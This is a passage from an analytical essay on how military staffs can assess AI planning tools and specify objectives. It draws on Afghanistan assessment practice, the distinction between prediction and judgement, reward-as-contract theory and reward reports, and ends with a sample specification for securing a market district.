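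The other half of Allen's system relied on written answers to seven main questions of the kind a legislature might ask, such as whether Afghan forces could secure the country. Staff sections at his headquarters answered in prose and had to supply facts from which a reader could reach roughly the same conclusion. Each set of answers ended with the main obstacles to progress, the risk of not overcoming them, and a forecast for the next six months.

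Analysts ranked the obstacles by risk, and in January 2012 they found eleven that posed a high or extremely high risk to NATO's main goal. The chief of staff sent the top five to a conference of commanders. Allen could then order changes to the plan, move resources, reorganise units or ask higher command for help. Like Connable's contextual assessment, the method kept local explanations. It also included a process for using them to make decisions, which many long reports lack.

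Schroden calls this system a best practice, but he helped to build it. His evidence is that the discussions led to action and that Allen was satisfied and kept using the method. That shows the assessments were useful to the commander, which matters, but not that they were accurate. Schroden acknowledges that commands assessed their own work, that the quality of analysis varied, and that the results depended heavily on a core team of three or four skilled people. The process also took about two months from first notice to the conference, so nobody could repeat it for every plan that a tool produces in seconds.

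A shorter version would suit a planning tool. Before the commander approves a plan, an officer could write half a page on how it is supposed to achieve the purpose, with enough facts for a colleague to check the reasoning. For a plan with ten raids a month, the officer would have to explain why residents would tolerate them. The exercise would lose much of its value if a language model drafted the half page, since the point is to make somebody think the plan through.

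### Prediction and judgement

With all of these remedies, someone still has to decide what success is. Goldfarb and Lindsay, then at the University of Toronto, explain that role by distinguishing prediction from judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, such as how many traders will come to market if the police open a post, while judgement determines what the results are worth. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which they argue makes judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

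In their view, defining the utility function is "the consummate act of judgment". For an armed force, this means setting objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement. They classify tasks by how good the data are and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
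| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Planning falls in the bottom left, but planning for the market district probably belongs in the bottom right, because the brigade has few reliable data on who pays the tax and people disagree about what a secure district is. If the staff replaces "secure" with "no attacks for thirty days", the judgement seems well defined, which would move the task to the top right. The data are no better than before, so the task is now in the box marked as risky, though the staff may think it has made the problem easier.

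The classification works better for parts of a plan than for whole plans. Scheduling fuel for the police posts is a task for software, but people need to choose which villages get a post first, because that involves deciding whose protection can be delayed.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values now looks too strong. Software can estimate the weight on attacks implied by a commander's past decisions, or show that she has to decide whether one more civilian death is worth 12 percentage points. A language model can list ten meanings of "secure the district" for her to choose from. People often find out what they want by looking at options, and a tool that produces varied options quickly could help with that.

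Helping someone clarify a goal can also shape it. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A commander who asks a model what she should value may adopt the first sensible-sounding answer. She would be safer writing down her priorities first, then using the model to look for gaps and contradictions.

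The claim about who should decide holds up better than the claim about how much AI can help, because a commander, unlike software, answers to a government for choosing between residents' safety and her soldiers' safety. But the line between prediction and judgement is less clear than the table makes it look, because choosing what to predict is itself a judgement. If a tool forecasts attacks but not disputes taken to court, whoever chose those forecasts has made part of the decision before the commander sees anything.

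In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect war with AI to involve considerable organisational friction and controversy. Their earlier paper describes one source of this. If an organisation can specify its judgement in advance, senior leaders can make the choice once and apply it everywhere. If not, junior people have to keep making it, and eventually "everyone is responsible, and no one is". The brigade needs to settle in advance who may change the definition of success.

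### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions to contracts. Economists have long recognised that nearly every contract is incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen, some terms would cost too much to write, and a court could not check others. Designers of rewards have the same difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated mistakes in rewards as normal and examined how people cope with gaps in contracts.

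Shared norms and law are one way to fill gaps in instructions. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and somebody puts a vase in his path. His contract does not mention vases, but he walks around it because he knows what his employer would say and what a court might make him pay. A robot rewarded on the same terms has no incentive to avoid the vase unless someone also builds in those norms. The captain who moved his patrol from the flooded road to the footpath filled a gap in his orders in much the same way as the worker.

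Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strongly rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weak rewards. This supports having a planning tool search less aggressively for high-scoring plans whenever the score leaves out something important. Other work on contracts concerns who has the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. In the brigade, a named officer should make such decisions instead of leaving them to the tool's default settings.

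The comparison is limited because software, unlike a worker who wants his wages and fears a lawsuit, has no interests for a court to threaten. Rewriting a reward is also easier than renegotiating a contract, because the software does not bargain. This helps when the brigade finds a mistake, but it also makes redefining success after a bad month easy for an officer. NATO's command in Afghanistan changed its method of assessment repeatedly between 2009 and 2012, mostly when a new general arrived, and each change made it harder to compare one year with the next. An organisation therefore needs a way to revise its measures that does not let the people whose work is being assessed change them alone.

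### Records and responsibility

A written record makes revisions visible. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers of reinforcement-learning systems keep a "reward report" and update it throughout the system's life. The report would list the kinds of feedback the system uses and the performance metrics the designers considered, and explain why they chose the rewards. It would also state when they must revise the report in light of the system's performance. Gilbert and colleagues had civilian uses in mind, such as social media and electricity grids, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit the reports. An armed force would probably classify much of the content, so an inspector with the right clearance would have to audit it on the public's behalf.

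The report is useful because the main risks in reinforcement learning come from how people specify the task, and testing the finished system may not reveal them. A brigade's report might record that the staff considered counting disputes taken to court and dropped the idea because the data arrived late. A successor who could get the data sooner would know to add that measure. Still, a staff can document a bad measure thoroughly and keep using it.

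Probasco and colleagues focus on the units that use such tools. They recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which a tool may operate, and that operators train and, for lethal operations, pass examinations. Units would recertify regularly, and each would have a responsible AI officer, comparable to a safety officer, who documents mishaps and reports them to a higher authority.

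These are sensible duties, and existing rules leave room for them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to tools that give commanders ranked courses of action. But a system for reporting mishaps may miss the failure that matters most here. When the Air Force bombed hamlets because of their low scores, the computer did what its designers intended, so nobody would have reported a malfunction. The officer's form should have a box for cases in which the tool worked but the measure was wrong.

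Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. A tool may predict quite accurately how far a truck can drive but have very little basis for predicting what shopkeepers will do. When it records both forecasts, it should not present them in the same format, because that would suggest they deserve equal confidence.

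### A specification for the market district

A specification for the brigade planner who wanted to "secure" the market district might look like this. The numbers are invented, and a real staff would set its own.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Traders reach the market without paying the insurgents, so that the district council and its police can govern without foreign troops |
| Main indicators, by village | Share of traders who paid the insurgents in the past month; share of disputes that residents take to the official court; days on which police posts ran without foreign soldiers |
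| Background indicators | Who holds the roads after dark; attacks; patrols completed |
| Limits | No deliberate harm to civilians; a pessimistic forecast of no more than one civilian death per operation, with a legal review of every plan; the market stays open; no more than three raids a month |
| Review dates | Monthly; a full review in June and another in September; a last one six months after the troops leave |
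| Withdrawal | The tool stops using an indicator if a spot check of 20 records finds three or more false, if data are missing from over a quarter of villages, or if the reported tax falls for two months while no more traders come to market |

The software first removes plans that break a limit. It then shows a forecast range for each main indicator, without combining them into a total. The number of attacks is shown as background information because it can be a good or bad sign depending on who holds the roads. The number of patrols is included to help explain results, so a plan gets no credit for adding more of them.

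For the two original plans, the tool would show that police posts free an extra 25 per cent of traders from the tax and large sweeps free 5 per cent. It would show as background that the sweeps reduce attacks more. The commander could still choose the sweeps, for example if the police were not yet able to hold a post, but she would have to write down why.

The brigade's limit is three raids a month because it lacks experience with more. The commander may raise the limit by one raid at a time and wait for the results. In the earlier example, she would have reached four raids, the best number, and then five. The value fell from 8 to 7.5 at five, so she could have returned to four. Real results would be noisier and slower, so she might need several months at each step.

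Spot checks catch large problems better than small ones. If 30 per cent of the survey records are false, a check of 20 will find at least three about 96 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent are false, it will do so only about a third of the time. If 5 per cent are false, which a staff might tolerate, the check would still suspend the indicator about one month in thirteen. A larger sample would do better, but each extra interview exposes another trader to some risk.

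The last condition for withdrawal is meant to detect when insurgents have moved their collection from the road to traders' homes and frightened the traders into denying it. Bad weather could also keep traders away, so withdrawal should start an inquiry. During the inquiry, the staff keeps collecting the data, but the tool stops using them to compare plans.

The brigade commander signs the specification and sets the trade-offs, and the minister's office confirms the purpose. An assessor at the next headquarters up, whose promotion does not depend on the brigade's results, can withdraw an indicator. The commander can also suspend one, but needs the assessor's agreement to restore or replace it. Zvijac favours separating assessors from planners for a similar reason, to avoid groupthink. In Schroden's experience, commands may be more candid with colleagues than with outsiders, so the assessor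 should read the brigade's own explanations before overruling it.

New commanders may add indicators but must keep using the old ones for six months. Schroden describes a "saw tooth" pattern in which each arriving unit rated its area worse than the last unit had and then reported steady improvement until it left. Overlapping measures and a review by the assessor at each handover would make that pattern easier to spot.

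None of this helps if the minister mainly wants the troops home before the election, whether or not the police can cope. The assessor cannot fix that by withdrawing an indicator, so the commander would have to ask the minister either to change the purpose or to accept a later date.
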